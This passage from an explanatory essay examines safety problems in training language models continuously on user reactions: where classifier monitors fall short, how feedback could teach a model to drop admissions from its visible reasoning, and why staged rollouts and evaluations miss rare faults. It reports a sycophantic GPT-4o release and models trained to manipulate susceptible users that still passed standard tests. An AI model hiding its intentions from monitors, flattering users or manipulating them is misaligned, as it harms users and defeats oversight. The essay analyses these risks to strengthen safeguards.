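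Such a system works fast enough for a five-hour loop, and it can catch a dangerous action that no test anticipated. But it detects particular events, so it is poorly suited to catching a slow change in which each reply seems reasonable. The classifiers may also need testing after each update, because engineers develop them using a particular model's internal activity, and further training could change what the same pattern of activity means.

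Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI recommends hiding this reasoning from the software that scores a model in training, because the model could otherwise learn to conceal its intentions. In live learning, users' reactions replace those scores. If users could read the reasoning and disliked an admission in it, their reactions might teach the model to leave such admissions out. To preserve this kind of monitoring, a company might have to hide the reasoning from the users whose reactions it trains on.

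### Staged rollout and missed faults

A company can limit the damage from a bad checkpoint by giving it to a few users first. This works well for common faults but not for rare ones. Suppose a chat service sends a million replies an hour and uses a new checkpoint for 1% of them for the first hour. If a serious fault affects one reply in 100,000, the 10,000 trial replies have only about a 10% chance of including it. If every user then gets the new checkpoint, about 40 replies would contain the fault over the next four hours.

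A longer trial would reveal more faults, but the company would wait longer for enough reactions to train the next checkpoint. Training on reactions to the old checkpoint in the meantime would make the data less on-policy. OpenAI accepted a similar delay in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and tested smaller ones.

Full evaluations also miss faults. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in its prepared tests and in a trial with users. Williams and colleagues trained models to manipulate a few susceptible people, and those models looked normal on standard tests. After the GPT-4o case, OpenAI accepted that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtler problems.

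Supporters of live learning can fairly argue that if users will find some faults anyway, a company should be able to repair them quickly. The fastest repair for a serious fault is usually to restore an earlier checkpoint, which live learning would make harder. OpenAI could return to a version of GPT-4o that people had already used for about a month and whose faults it largely knew. In a live loop, the previous checkpoint would be five hours old and would probably share the fault, while the last one to pass a full evaluation could be weeks out of date.
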